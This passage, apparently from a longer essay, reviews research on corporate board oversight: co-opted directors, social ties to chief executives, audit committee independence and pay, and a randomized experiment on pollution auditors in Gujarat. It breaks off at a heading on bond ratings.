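Directors were more active before the vote. They asked for more information on 8% of the issues they discussed, ranging from 1% at one firm to 21% at another. They also took an initiative on about 8%, such as adjusting a detail of the proposal or writing a new policy. One board spent two meetings rewriting the rules on which employees got a company car. In 63% of meetings, the board asked for more information, took an initiative or voted against the chief executive at least once. Counting refusals misses most of what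 these boards did, as the bargaining model of an approval gate would suggest, although much of their activity concerned audits, contracts and staff rather than the direction of the business.

The minutes also show how a disagreement can disappear before a vote. Two boards thought their chief executives' budgets were much too large. One told its chief executive to write another with large cuts. The other approved the budget after its chief executive said that interfering in it came close to a vote of no confidence in him.

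Government ministers, not the chief executives, appointed these Israeli directors, and the firms paid them between $185 and $350 a meeting. Their boards hardly ever refused the chief executive, even though they owed him nothing, so a low rate of refusal elsewhere can't by itself show that directors are captive. But the Israeli directors also had little to gain by objecting. Ministers reappointed them regardless of how they or the firm had performed, and they generally had some connection to the ministers. Because chief executives chose none of the directors in the sample, the minutes can't show whether directors they did choose would have refused even less often.

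### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

Companies rarely reveal who first suggested a director, so Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, used the date each director joined. They measured co-option, the share of the board that joined after the current chief executive took office. They assumed only that he had some influence over these appointments, even if he proposed none of the directors, since he at least approves the list of candidates.

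Their sample was the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies, from 1996 to 2010. On average 69% of directors were independent and 47% were co-opted. The main analysis compared each firm with itself in different years, so permanent differences between firms can't explain the results. It looked at what happened when co-option rose by one standard deviation, for example from the average of 47% to 79%:

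- **Dismissal.** Boards are more likely to dismiss a chief executive whose shares have done worse than the market. That link weakened by almost two-thirds, and it all but vanished where every director had arrived after him.
- **Pay.** The chief executive's pay rose by 7%, or about $345,000 a year.
- **Pay tied to results.** Higher pay might be fair if it came with more risk. But his wealth was no more sensitive to the share price under a co-opted board, and it may have been less so.
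- **Investment.** Capital spending rose by 3%. This would fit a chief executive who wants a bigger company to run, though Coles and colleagues could not tell whether the extra spending hurt shareholders. The effect was not statistically significant when they compared firms within an industry instead of each firm with itself.

The dismissal result rests on a rough measure. Firms rarely admit to sacking anyone, so Coles and colleagues treated any departure before the age of 60 as forced. This counts a 55-year-old who leaves for a better job as dismissed and misses a 61-year-old whom the board pushes out. The Israeli minutes suggest that using press reports would not solve the problem, because at least two of the four departures there looked voluntary but were not. In one, the firm's operating figures got so bad that the chief executive stopped reporting them. Directors eventually told him he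 was the wrong person for the job, he found another job, and the public announcement thanked him for his contribution.

One estimate also seems to conflict with the idea that co-opted directors protect their chief executive. At firms whose shares had only matched the market, chief executives left before age 60 more often under co-opted boards. This may be an artefact. The analysis could include only firms that had such a departure during the period, and a departing chief executive usually has some co-opted directors, while the successor starts with almost none.

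### Why the date predicts more than the label

Coles and colleagues also tested the usual measure, the share of directors who are independent. It explained little about dismissal or pay once they accounted for co-option.

Suppose a board has ten members, seven of them independent. When a new chief executive starts, all seven are already there, and some of them probably hired him. Ten years later, after the usual retirements, perhaps two of the seven remain and five independent newcomers have replaced the others. The board is still 70% independent, but the share of seats held by independent directors who predate him has fallen from 70% to 20%. At the average firm in the sample, independence likewise stayed near 69% while the independent directors who predated the chief executive gradually left.

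Coles and colleagues used the term non-co-opted independence for the share of the board made up of independent directors who had joined before the chief executive took office. It averaged about a third. Where it was higher, boards tied dismissal more closely to results, paid the chief executive less and invested less. Where more of the board were independent directors who had joined later, all three patterns were reversed. The usual measure of board independence counts both groups together, so their effects tend to cancel out. This may be why decades of research on board independence had produced weak and mixed results.

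A third of the board can't win a vote, so if the longer-serving directors are responsible for the difference, they must influence the others. They might ask awkward questions that newer colleagues avoid. They also know that they chose the chief executive and can choose another. The data suggest that they are less inclined to defend him than other directors are, even though they hired him.

Co-option rises with a chief executive's time in office, so its apparent effects could simply reflect tenure. Coles and colleagues controlled for tenure, and then repeated the analysis using only the part of co-option that tenure could not explain. The pay result barely changed. The dismissal result kept its direction, but it was weaker on their main measure, and in one version it could easily have been due to chance. Tenure alone also weakened the link between poor results and dismissal, but it had no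 effect on pay. The evidence that co-opted boards pay more is therefore firmer than the evidence that they are slower to dismiss.

### Friends, classmates and charities

A director can also have ties to the chief executive that date from long before either joined the firm. In *It pays to have friends* (2009), Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim looked for such ties at the hundred largest American companies between 1996 and 2005. They counted a director as socially tied to the chief executive if the two had at least two things in common from a list that included military service, attending the same university at about the same time, region of birth, academic subject and industry. By the conventional test, 87% of the boards had an independent majority. The share fell to 62% when Hwang and Kim stopped counting socially tied directors as independent.

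Only the stricter test predicted pay. Boards on which most directors were independent in both senses paid the chief executive about $3.3 million a year less, when average pay was $12.8 million. They also tied his pay and his job more closely to results. The share of socially tied directors grew with his time in office, which suggests that chief executives who influence appointments favour people like themselves.

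The measure is crude, because it counts a director and a chief executive as tied if both grew up in the Midwest and studied economics, even if they dislike each other. The pay gap might also reflect what a well-connected executive is worth. In *The Price of a CEO's Rolodex*, Engelberg, Gao and Parsons (2012) found that each extra connection to an executive or director outside the firm raised a chief executive's pay by about $17,000, and that this was unrelated to how well the firm was governed. At that rate, though, a chief executive would need about 190 extra connections to earn another $3.3 million. The value of outside connections also doesn't explain why boards with ties to the chief executive react less to poor results.

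Money can create a similar tie even when the director doesn't receive it. *Affiliated Corporate Donations and Director Independence* reports that chief executives received more excess pay when their firm gave to charities linked to members of the pay committee.

### Misconduct and unreadable reports

*Fiduciary duty or loyalty?* (Zaman, Atawnah and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to testing how co-option affects harm to people other than shareholders. It matches the co-option figures to a database of penalties against American companies from 2001 to 2015. A rise of one standard deviation in co-option went with a 4.3% rise in misconduct, worth about $323,000 in fines. The link was strongest for environmental and workplace violations. Co-opted directors also proposed fewer agenda items, attended fewer meetings and were paid more than was normal in their industry.

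The effect is small, and fines reflect only detected misconduct. A more serious problem is that some firms may be prone to both misconduct and pliant boards. Zaman and colleagues addressed this in several ways, the most interesting of which was to study firms whose chief executives died suddenly. The successor inherits directors he did not choose, so co-option drops at once for reasons unrelated to the firm's conduct. The results agreed with the main finding. But a sudden death also removes the chief executive, and if he was responsible for the misconduct, it would fall regardless of who sat on the board.

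The link between co-option and misconduct was stronger where directors had more of their careers at stake, which is evidence against the view that reputation gives directors enough incentive to restrain the chief executive. Chinese directors with long careers ahead of them were the most willing to dissent, but American directors in that position seem to have been easier to influence when the chief executive had helped appoint them.

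Researchers have since linked co-option to many other failings, from earnings manipulation to share price crashes, though the links vary a lot in size. Tunyi, Hussain and colleagues, in *Co-opted Boards and the Obfuscation of Financial Reports*, examined 9,620 annual reports by 1,076 American firms and found that firms with more co-opted boards wrote less readable reports. But a rise of one standard deviation in co-option made reports only 0.023 of a standard deviation harder to read, too little for a reader to notice.

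*The bright side of co-opted boards* reports that co-opted boards promote innovation, mainly through their independent members. The proposed reason is that a chief executive who doesn't fear dismissal after one bad year can back research that may fail. Coles and colleagues found preliminary signs that co-option raised the value of firms that depend heavily on research and specialised skills. This evidence bears on whether firms should want a strict board. It is consistent with the finding that co-opted boards restrain the chief executive less, because the proposed benefit depends on that weaker restraint.

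### Boards as a result of the firm's success

Firms don't get their boards at random, which complicates all these comparisons. According to Hermalin and Weisbach (2003), in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, boards seem to change with the chief executive's bargaining power relative to the existing directors. A chief executive with several good years behind him is hard to replace, and he can use that strength to get friendlier directors. The board also has less reason to dismiss him, because one bad year after many good ones is probably bad luck.

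An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 100 firms have a proven chief executive, 100 have an unproven one, and all 200 have a bad year. Every board, friendly or not, dismisses 5% of the proven chief executives and 20% of the unproven ones. But 80 of the proven chief executives have obtained friendly boards, compared with 20 of the unproven ones.

| Board | Proven chief executives | Unproven chief executives | Dismissals | Dismissal rate |
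|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 80 | 20 | 4 + 4 | 8% |
| Other | 20 | 80 | 1 + 16 | 17% |

Friendly boards appear to halve the risk of dismissal, even though friendliness changed no decision. Comparing each firm with itself over time, as Coles and colleagues did, doesn't remove this misleading association, because a chief executive's standing also changes over time.

Because firms choose their own boards, comparisons between firms can also miss a real effect. Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach reported that board composition was unrelated to company performance in the research they surveyed. Researchers would find this even if boards mattered a great deal, provided every firm had already chosen the board that suited it best.

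The higher pay under co-opted boards could have the same cause, since a proven chief executive can bargain for money as well as for friendly directors. The misconduct finding is harder to explain this way, because there is no obvious reason why a strong record would lead to more pollution fines.

### Firms that had to change

The best method so far has been to study firms that a rule forced to change their boards, as Duchin and colleagues did. Other researchers have studied whether boards became tougher on their chief executives after stock exchanges required independent majorities and nominating committees.

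Independent directors did restrain chief executives, according to Guo and Masulis (2015) in *Board Structure and Monitoring*. Compared with firms that already complied, firms that had to add independent directors, or to make their nominating committee fully independent, became more likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor results. Making the nominating committee independent had this effect even at firms whose boards were already independent, and the effect was larger where the chief executive had previously sat on the committee. This is probably the best evidence on how much it matters who chooses the directors, because the boards at those firms already counted as independent and became stricter once the chief executive lost a formal role in choosing their members.

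Coles and colleagues used the same rules, which were meant to make boards independent of the chief executive but increased co-option. Firms without an independent majority complied by adding directors, all of whom joined after the current chief executive. When Coles and colleagues used this forced increase to estimate the effect of co-option, chief executives at firms with more co-opted boards again earned more. The dismissal result pointed the same way but was statistically weak, and the investment result could have been due to chance.

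These two studies seem to conflict, since new independent directors made boards stricter in one and more beholden to the chief executive in the other, but both may be right. Lixiong Guo and Ronald Masulis compared firms that had to change their boards with firms that did not. Coles and colleagues asked whether, among the firms that had to change, those with more co-opted directors were less strict. An outsider who replaces one of the chief executive's employees could be an improvement and still be a weaker check than an outsider who joined the board before the chief executive took office. A new director chosen by an independent committee may also owe the chief executive little, in which case counting her as co-opted because she joined after him overstates his influence.

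Rule changes don't solve the problem completely, because firms that had to add independent directors could still decide which ones. The doubt about Duchin and colleagues' figures applies here too, because the same reforms also made firms deal with other weaknesses. Coles and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that the other reforms affected compliant and non-compliant firms equally, which is doubtful if the non-compliant ones had more to fix. Their estimate for pay implies that going from no co-opted directors to all co-opted directors would more than double a chief executive's pay, whereas their main analysis put the rise at about a quarter. An estimate that large probably reflects something besides the board.

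Chief executives also adapted to the rule. In *Unintended Consequences of the Independent Board Requirement on CEO Power*, Kim and Lu found that those affected by it filled more of their senior management with former colleagues and with people hired or promoted during their own tenure. In *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?* (2016), they report that this did not happen at firms where the chief executive's social ties to the independent directors increased. Chief executives seem to have looked for allies among their managers when they couldn't have them on the board.

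A board can become more independent of the chief executive but less able to find out what he is doing if he has picked all the other executives and the board relies on them to check what he tells it. However, Kim and Lu found that closer ties between the chief executive and his managers were associated with better performance at firms that outsiders had difficulty learning about.

### What would settle it

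The evidence so far suggests that who chose a director matters more than whether the director is formally independent. Among directors who all pass the formal test, several measures of closeness to the chief executive predict weaker oversight, and boards became stricter when chief executives lost their place in the selection process. But nobody has randomly assigned directors to companies, and the existing studies don't show whether any leniency arises because directors feel indebted to the chief executive or hope he will keep them, or because he picked people who already agreed with him.

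An experiment could tell these apart. Suppose a few hundred companies each had one vacancy for an independent director, and a lottery decided how each would fill it:

- At some, the chief executive's preferred candidate gets the seat.
- At others, a second lottery picks from a list of candidates he would accept.
- At the rest, an outside body chooses from equally qualified people, without consulting him.

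If reputation and legal duty are enough to make directors restrain the chief executive, all three groups should behave alike. If directors are lenient because they feel obliged to him, those chosen by lottery should be stricter than those he picked, even though he would have been happy with either. If he mainly picks people who agree with him, the lottery winners should be about as lenient as his own choices, and only the outside body's candidates should be stricter.

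The experiment would need full minutes because outright refusals are so rare. Even if every vote were independent, researchers would need about 900 votes in each group to detect a doubling in opposition from 2.5% to 5% of votes. The two groups together would require a year of votes from roughly 15 to 20 companies like the Israeli ones. The real number would be much higher, because votes on the same board are not independent and one new director in ten may not change the board's decision. Recording each director's questions, requests and amendments would give researchers more data than votes alone.

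Some existing appointments come close to the third group, such as directors chosen by ministers or minority shareholders. These choices aren't random, and the ministers and shareholders have interests of their own. But on boards where the chief executive influenced the other appointments, researchers could still compare directors from both sources considering the same proposal, as Jiang and colleagues did with older and younger directors in China.

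## Audit committees: who picks the members and how they are paid

Audit committees give researchers more to check than whole boards do, because they oversee the company's published accounts, and a company that gets its accounts wrong may have to correct them in public. Congress has also regulated these committees more closely than most other parts of the board.

### What the committee does and what the law changed

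An audit committee typically has three or four members. They meet regularly with the outside auditor and the company's finance managers to review the accounts, the audit and the internal controls (procedures meant to prevent errors and theft). Much of this work is settling disagreements. Suppose a company has sold $200 million of goods on credit. If managers expect customers to leave 2% of that unpaid and the auditor expects 4%, their profit figures differ by $4 million, though both sides may be honest. *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management* (Klein, 2000) describes the committee as an arbiter that weighs the two views and brokers a more accurate figure.

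The stock exchanges' rules on who could serve on an audit committee were vague until December 1999. The stricter rules adopted that month still let a company appoint one member with ties to it if the board thought this served the company's interests, so a committee of three needed only two independent members.

Congress went further in section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which told the SEC to make the exchanges refuse to list any company whose audit committee fell short of several standards. According to *SEC Issues Final Rules for Audit Committees of Listed Companies*, every member must now be independent, with limited exemptions, and may not accept consulting, advisory or similar fees from the company. This is stricter than the ordinary test of formal independence, and Weinblatt's consulting contract with Merck would have kept him off the company's audit committee.

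Section 301 also made the committee directly responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the outside auditor, so that managers would no longer choose the people who check their figures. *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?* (Mayhew and Pike, 2004) tested this idea in laboratory experiments that varied who could hire and fire the auditor, and the results favoured taking that power from managers. An experiment with experienced auditors, reported in *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments*, also supports this. Auditors who had filled in a checklist of required disclosures became more lenient about aggressive accounting, and the effect was stronger when management had hired them than when an independent audit committee had. But the auditor's fee still comes from the company rather than from a common pool.

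The law doesn't specify who should choose the audit committee's members, and it doesn't limit their fees for serving, which the company can pay in shares or options.

### Whether independent members help

Researchers can't see most accounting tricks, so they look at accruals, the part of a company's profit that it has not yet received or paid in cash. Some accruals are normal for a company of a given type, but a large unexplained remainder, in either direction, suggests earnings management, meaning that managers have been adjusting the figures.

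Klein studied 687 large American companies before the new law. In the 2002 paper, companies with more independent audit committees had smaller abnormal accruals, and abnormal accruals rose sharply when a committee became less independent. The effects were strongest where outsiders were a minority. In a 2000 draft, Klein found a significant link only among committees without an independent majority, and no difference between wholly independent committees and the rest. A majority can outvote a conflicted colleague, so replacing that colleague may change few decisions. On this evidence, Congress's last step, requiring all members to be independent instead of most, was the least likely to matter.

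Later studies mostly find that independence helps. *Audit committee effectiveness, audit quality and earnings management* pools 58 studies and finds less earnings management where audit committees are more independent. Chaudhary and Verma (2025) pooled 108 studies in *Does corporate governance curb earnings management?* and also found a link between governance and earnings management, although it varied with the country's wealth and culture and with how researchers estimated accruals. Wehrhahn and Velte reviewed 71 studies using data from after the 2002 reforms in *The relationship between audit committees, external auditors, and internal control systems* and reported that independent committees were better at getting weak controls fixed.

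Nearly every listed American company now has a fully independent audit committee, so formal independence can no longer explain why some committees do better than others.

### Members the chief executive chose

Before the reforms, many chief executives took part openly in choosing directors. Shivdasani and Yermack, in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, found that companies appointed fewer independent directors and more outsiders with conflicts of interest when the chief executive sat on the nominating committee or when there was no such committee. They also found that share prices reacted less favourably to the announcement of a new independent director if the chief executive had been involved in the selection.

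*CEO Involvement in Selecting Board Members, Audit Committee Effectiveness, and Restatements* (Carcello, Neal and colleagues, 2011) found that firms with independent audit committees had fewer restatements of their accounts, but that this association faded when the chief executive helped choose directors. Studies of co-option found the same pattern for dismissal and pay.

The exchanges have since required independent nominating committees, but chief executives seem to have kept some influence. Companies must disclose whether their audit committee includes a financial expert, and *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts* (2023) found that effective experts were less likely to chair the committee at companies with powerful chief executives. Where effective experts were missing, powerful chief executives used their accounting discretion to meet or just beat analysts'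 profit forecasts. The experts were apparently not avoiding these companies, so the more likely explanation is that chief executives used informal channels, such as friends on the nominating committee.

Bruynseels and Cardinaels (2014), in *The audit committee*, studied friendship directly, using American companies from 2004 to 2008, when section 301 already applied. CPA Practice Advisor's *Study Says Many CEOs are Too Friendly with Audit Committees* (2014) reports that almost 40% of about 2,000 companies had social ties between the chief executive and the audit committee, and that on those committees nearly half the members had one. Liesbeth Bruynseels and Eddy Cardinaels separated three kinds of tie. Having worked together elsewhere made no significant difference, and neither did having attended the same university. Belonging to the same club, charity or other leisure organisation did:

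- Companies reported larger discretionary accruals, a sign of earnings management.
- They paid their outside auditors less, which suggests a less thorough audit.
- Auditors of companies in financial trouble were less likely to warn that the company might not survive.
- Auditors reported fewer weaknesses in internal controls, and were more likely to report them late.

A shared golf club is a rough measure of friendship, and low audit fees could simply mean that the accounts were easy to audit. The last finding is also hard to interpret. Wehrhahn and Velte cite the study as evidence that social ties improve internal controls, apparently because they treat a reported weakness as a sign of poor controls. Bruynseels and Cardinaels took the lack of reports to mean that weaknesses were going unreported. The late reports support their interpretation, since a weakness reported late already existed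 before it was reported.

Bruynseels and Cardinaels suggest that chief executives who want to control the accounts may pick friends for the committee. If so, the appointments partly reflect that aim, and a chief executive who couldn't make them might find another way to get the figures he wanted. Bruynseels wants regulators to make companies publish these ties, because the data cost thousands of dollars, which few individual investors could afford.

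Closeness to the auditor seems to work differently from friendship with the chief executive, which was associated with worse audits. Christensen, Omer and colleagues studied audit committee members who were former partners of the company's outside audit firm. Companies with such a member were less likely to dismiss the firm, and their audits were better. Defenders of close overseers can cite this as a case where familiarity helped, but it was familiarity with the auditors, who help the committee check the chief executive.

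### Options and corrected accounts

An auditor may not own shares in a company it audits, because people assume that this would bias its judgement, but members of the committee that hires and supervises the auditor may own them. Many companies encourage or require directors to own shares, to give them the same interests as other shareholders.

Archambeault, DeZoort and Hermanson (2008), in *Audit Committee Incentive Compensation and Accounting Restatements*, compared 153 companies that had restated their accounts because of error or fraud with 153 similar companies that had not. They expected short-term pay to tempt audit committee members into tolerating flattering figures and long-term pay to make them careful. Short-term option grants were associated with more restatements, as predicted, but the long-term results contradicted the prediction.

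A simple example suggests why long-term options might not help. Suppose a member can let through an inflated profit figure that raises the share price from $50 to $55. If the error comes to light, the price falls to $40. If not, it stays at $55. Put the chance of discovery at 40%. Then what she can expect from approving the figure depends on what she holds:

- A share that she can sell immediately gains $5.
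- A share that she must keep until any error would have come out loses $1 on average, which is 60% of $5 minus 40% of $10.
- An option to buy a share at $50, which she must keep for the same time, gains $3 on average. If the price falls to $40 she doesn't use the option, so the scandal costs her nothing.

The waiting period makes the shareholder careful, but not the option holder. Evidence from real companies fits this fairly well. Keune and Johnstone (2015), in *Audit Committee Incentives and the Resolution of Detected Misstatements*, studied errors that had already been found but that managers wanted to leave uncorrected. When audit committee members held more long-term options, managers were more likely to be allowed to leave errors that raised profits uncorrected at companies that had just missed, met or beaten analysts' forecasts, where a small error matters most to the share price.

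Share ownership by audit committee members has a better record than stock options, though not all the evidence favors it. Klein's draft found smaller abnormal accruals at companies with a large outside shareholder on the audit committee. Among the studies that Wehrhahn and Velte reviewed, one found that companies fixed weak controls more often when committee members owned more of the stock, and another found more control weaknesses where members had option plans. A third, however, found that companies disclosed less about their controls when members held more shares.

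None of these studies assigned pay at random, and companies that pay in options may be young and fast-growing, with accounts that are harder to get right. Restatements are also an imperfect measure, because somebody has to admit the error. Srinivasan found that directors lose board seats after a restatement, which gives them a reason to avoid one. An experiment by Hunton and Rose (2008) found that experienced directors resisted necessary restatements to protect their reputations. A company with no restatements may therefore have a careful committee or one that hides its mistakes.

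### The pay experiment

Magilke, Mayhew and Pike (2009), in *Are Independent Audit Committee Members Objective?*, avoided these problems by setting the pay themselves. Students played audit committee members in a laboratory market with current and future shareholders. Current shareholders benefit when accounts overstate the company's value, because they can sell to future shareholders at a higher price, while future shareholders benefit when accounts understate it, because they can buy for less.

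The experimenters compared three ways of paying the members. Some received no stock-like pay. Others received a bonus tied to the wealth of current shareholders, which resembles stock a director can sell soon. The rest received a bonus tied to the wealth of future shareholders. The experimenters could observe which way each member wanted to slant the report, so they did not have to infer it from accruals or restatements.

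Magilke and colleagues found that audit committee members preferred aggressive reports when their pay was tied to current shareholders' interests, and overly cautious ones, at current shareholders' expense, when it was tied to future shareholders' interests. Members with no stock-like pay were the most objective. The researchers concluded that direct cash pay gives the strongest incentive for unbiased reporting.

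The result for future shareholders is surprising because paying overseers for the long run is a common remedy for short-sightedness, yet here it biased them toward overly pessimistic figures. As with a mildly hostile overseer, that bias may be worth having if inflated figures do much more harm than pessimistic ones.

The cash result is also evidence against the strictest version of the view that a check constrains a firm only when the checker gains by objecting, because the members who did best had no bonus that depended on the report. But the experiment tested only pay and left out a real member's wish to keep a well-paid seat.

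### Directors who expect to be seen

Students have no professional reputation to lose, so experienced directors may behave differently. Rose, Mazza and colleagues (2013), in *The Influence of Director Stock Ownership and Board Discussion Transparency*, gave 72 working directors a case about an imaginary company whose managers had recorded $2.2 million of revenue from long contracts. The head of internal audit had compelling evidence that the right figure was $1.4 million. The managers insisted on their own figure, and the disputed amount was too small for the outside auditor to force a change.

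Each director learned at random whether to imagine owning no shares or owning shares worth at least four times the annual cash fee. Half in each group also learned that shareholders and auditors would see the minutes of the discussion. The directors then estimated how likely they were to side with the managers:

| | Minutes stay private | Minutes disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Owns no shares | 37% | 46% |
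| Owns shares | 63% | 34% |

Without disclosure, shares made directors much more willing to accept the inflated figure, as in the student experiment. Disclosure removed that effect. Directors with shares said that siding with the managers in public would harm their reputations, presumably because it would look self-interested. Directors without shares didn't share this worry, and some feared that news of a disagreement would hurt the share price. Disclosure didn't make them stricter, and the rise from 37% to 46% could be due to chance.

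These were small groups with imaginary shares. Chief executives or board chairs invited the participants, so the sample may lean towards directors who get on well with management. At least a third of the participants sat on no audit committee. *Audit Committee Compensation, Fairness, and the Resolution of Accounting Disagreements* (2012) reports a different result from an experiment with 56 audit committee members. Those who imagined receiving long-term options on top of cash were more likely to back the auditor in a dispute, apparently because they thought more about fairness to shareholders. This conflicts with the evidence from real option grants, possibly because imaginary options remind people whom they serve without giving them any money to lose.

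Disclosure can also backfire. In *The Effects of Key Audit Matters and Stock Ownership* (2024), 52 current and former German non-executive directors considered an accounting question, and some knew that the auditor's published report would describe the hardest issues in the audit. Knowing this generally made them prefer cautious accounting, but members who owned shares could treat the published warning as a disclaimer that excused a less cautious choice. The result probably differs from the American one because published minutes reveal how the directors handled the dispute, while the German disclosure reveals only what worried the auditor.

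### What other oversight bodies lack

Audit committees do little of the checking themselves. Smith School of Business' *The Illusion of Control at the Heart of Auditing* describes interviews with committee members at listed Canadian companies. Many felt they lacked the accounting knowledge for the job, and they took their lead from management and the outside auditor. This is weak oversight, but the auditor has at least examined the books and can contradict the managers, whereas a safety committee with no outside tester can follow only the managers.

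An audit committee also has a written standard to apply. In the experiment by Rose and colleagues, directors had two figures and a rule about how much revenue a part-finished contract earns. A member can cite such a rule without questioning the chief executive's judgement, which makes it easier to object. If nobody has written down how safe a product must be, a member whose shares would gain from its launch can more easily justify approving it. Pay in shares and options would probably distort judgement more in such cases than in accounting.

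Accounting errors often come to light, with help from regulators. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which also regulates audit committees, created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee the auditors of listed companies. In the example above, the long-term shareholder was careful because the inflated figure might be discovered. She lost by approving it when the chance of discovery was 40%, but she would gain if the chance were below one in three. A rule that makes overseers hold their shares for five years therefore doesn't protect people from harms that take decades to appear or are never traced to the product that caused them.

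In the student experiment, both the winners and the losers from a biased report were shareholders, so the experimenters could tie a member's pay to the interests of either group. No share scheme can tie pay to the interests of patients or passengers, so the argument for paying members in cash applies better to safety committees than the argument for paying them in long-held shares.

The findings about who picks the members probably carry over too. Friendship with the chief executive was associated with weaker oversight even where a standard, an auditor and a regulator were in place, and a friend should have more room to be lenient without them. The benefits of formal independence carry over less well, because much of an independent audit committee's effect comes from protecting the auditor who checks the accounts. Chinese regulators borrowed the audit committee from English-speaking countries,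 and *The impact of audit committee effectiveness on firms' outcomes in China* finds that powerful chief executives, concentrated ownership and government influence have kept it from working as intended.

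## Reviewers and approval gates paid by the firm they review

Congress stopped managers from choosing the outside auditor but left the company paying the fee. Many other reviewers are also paid by the firms they review. Factories pay the people who measure their pollution, borrowers pay the agencies that rate their debt, and Boeing pays the engineers who approve parts of its aircraft on the government's behalf.

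People disagree about whether reviewers are biased when the firm they review pays them, and whether ending that arrangement would remove the bias. If reviewers constrain a firm only when they gain by objecting, they should approve almost anything, but if reputation matters enough, careless reviewers should lose their licences or customers. An experiment in India tested this by changing who chose and paid the reviewers at randomly selected factories.

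### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays an audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

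The court added safeguards that look strict on paper. Audit teams need technical qualifications and must renew their certificates every two years. A team can audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator can revoke auditors' certificates for filing inaccurate reports.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that hardly anyone believed the plants' pollution audit reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the samples. The regulator barely looked at the reports, and industry went to court to abolish the scheme because the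 regulator did not act on them.

Working with the regulator, the researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, most of them textile factories, and put about half into a new system at random. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a typical audit and leave a small profit.
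- Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The remaining plants continued to hire and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of those plants, whose auditors didn't know this might happen.

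The re-checks showed that auditors under the old system often passed plants that exceeded pollution limits. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, including 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a reading is legal but not suspiciously low. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% above the limit. If plants had been aiming to stay just within the law, the colleges would have found the same cluster of readings below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits.

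The new system cut these false reports by about 80% but did not end them. Auditors still placed 39% of the soot and dust readings in the convenient band, while the colleges found only 14% there.

Plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The difference depends partly on a few plants in the old system with extreme readings, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues cap the highest values. They thought the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

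The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made the reductions and most of them were still over the limit afterwards. These were also the plants the regulator was most likely to threaten with closure or loss of power. It did so over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when the reading was just above the limit. So honest auditors changed what a plant did only where the plant expected the regulator to act on their reports.

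### The same auditors under both systems

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. Duflo and colleagues could therefore compare the same firm's work under each system, to check whether the new system looked better only because more honest auditors had volunteered for it.

A firm's readings were 18 percentage points more likely to show compliance when the plant had hired it than when the central pool was paying. That gap is about as large as the 15-point gap between the two groups of plants overall. The firms apparently knew how to measure pollution accurately and did so when the terms of the job rewarded it. This is good evidence for the claim, made about the Vioxx panel, that better people in the same positions would have done much the same.

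The evidence is less certain on a stricter measure, the gap between the auditor's reading and the college's reading at the same plant. This measure removes any real change in pollution. The new system raised auditors' readings relative to the college's by 0.21 standard deviations overall, but by only 0.15 when comparing each firm with itself, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. Far fewer plants had both readings, so this test was weaker.

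The comparison is also evidence against the idea that auditors became honest because they were better off. An audit firm that earned more under the new system would have had that money whichever plant it audited, yet it reported differently at the plants that still paid it directly.

### Why nobody can say which part worked

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, because 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubted that the parts would work alone:

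- If plants merely paid more, auditors could keep the extra money or hand some of it back to the client.
- If the colleges re-checked readings but plants still chose their auditors, a name for leniency would still win business.
- If the regulator assigned auditors at random but let the fee fall below the cost of sampling, auditors would still have a reason to invent the figures.

The higher fee was probably not the auditors' main reason for reporting honestly. The researchers estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees more than plants had been paying. On average, an auditor who stopped inventing readings and began measuring them therefore lost a little money on the job. The accuracy bonus didn't close the gap, since the best-paid auditors earned only 17,500 rupees more than the worst-paid.

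Fear of losing future work probably deterred auditors from inventing readings. An auditor who invented readings at ten plants, each with an independent 20% chance of a re-check, would have faced about an 89% chance of at least one. If a re-check exposed the false readings, the regulator could withdraw the auditor's certificate, and the researchers might not invite the auditor back.

The evidence on individual parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution under that system fell gradually through the first year, as it would if plants were cleaning up, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. Nothing else is known to have changed then, but the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so something else could have caused the jump. Auditors who had recently had a reading re-checked at an old-system plant also became more accurate at such plants, which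 suggests that the threat of a re-check matters by itself.

The experiment shows that most of the false reports disappeared when the firm no longer paid or chose its reviewer and someone checked the reviewer's work. It doesn't show that changing who pays is enough on its own. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the package's benefits at $7,300 per plant and its costs at $1,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They followed the plants for only two years, and with more time the colleges and the auditors might have begun to collude.

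### Who pays for a bond rating

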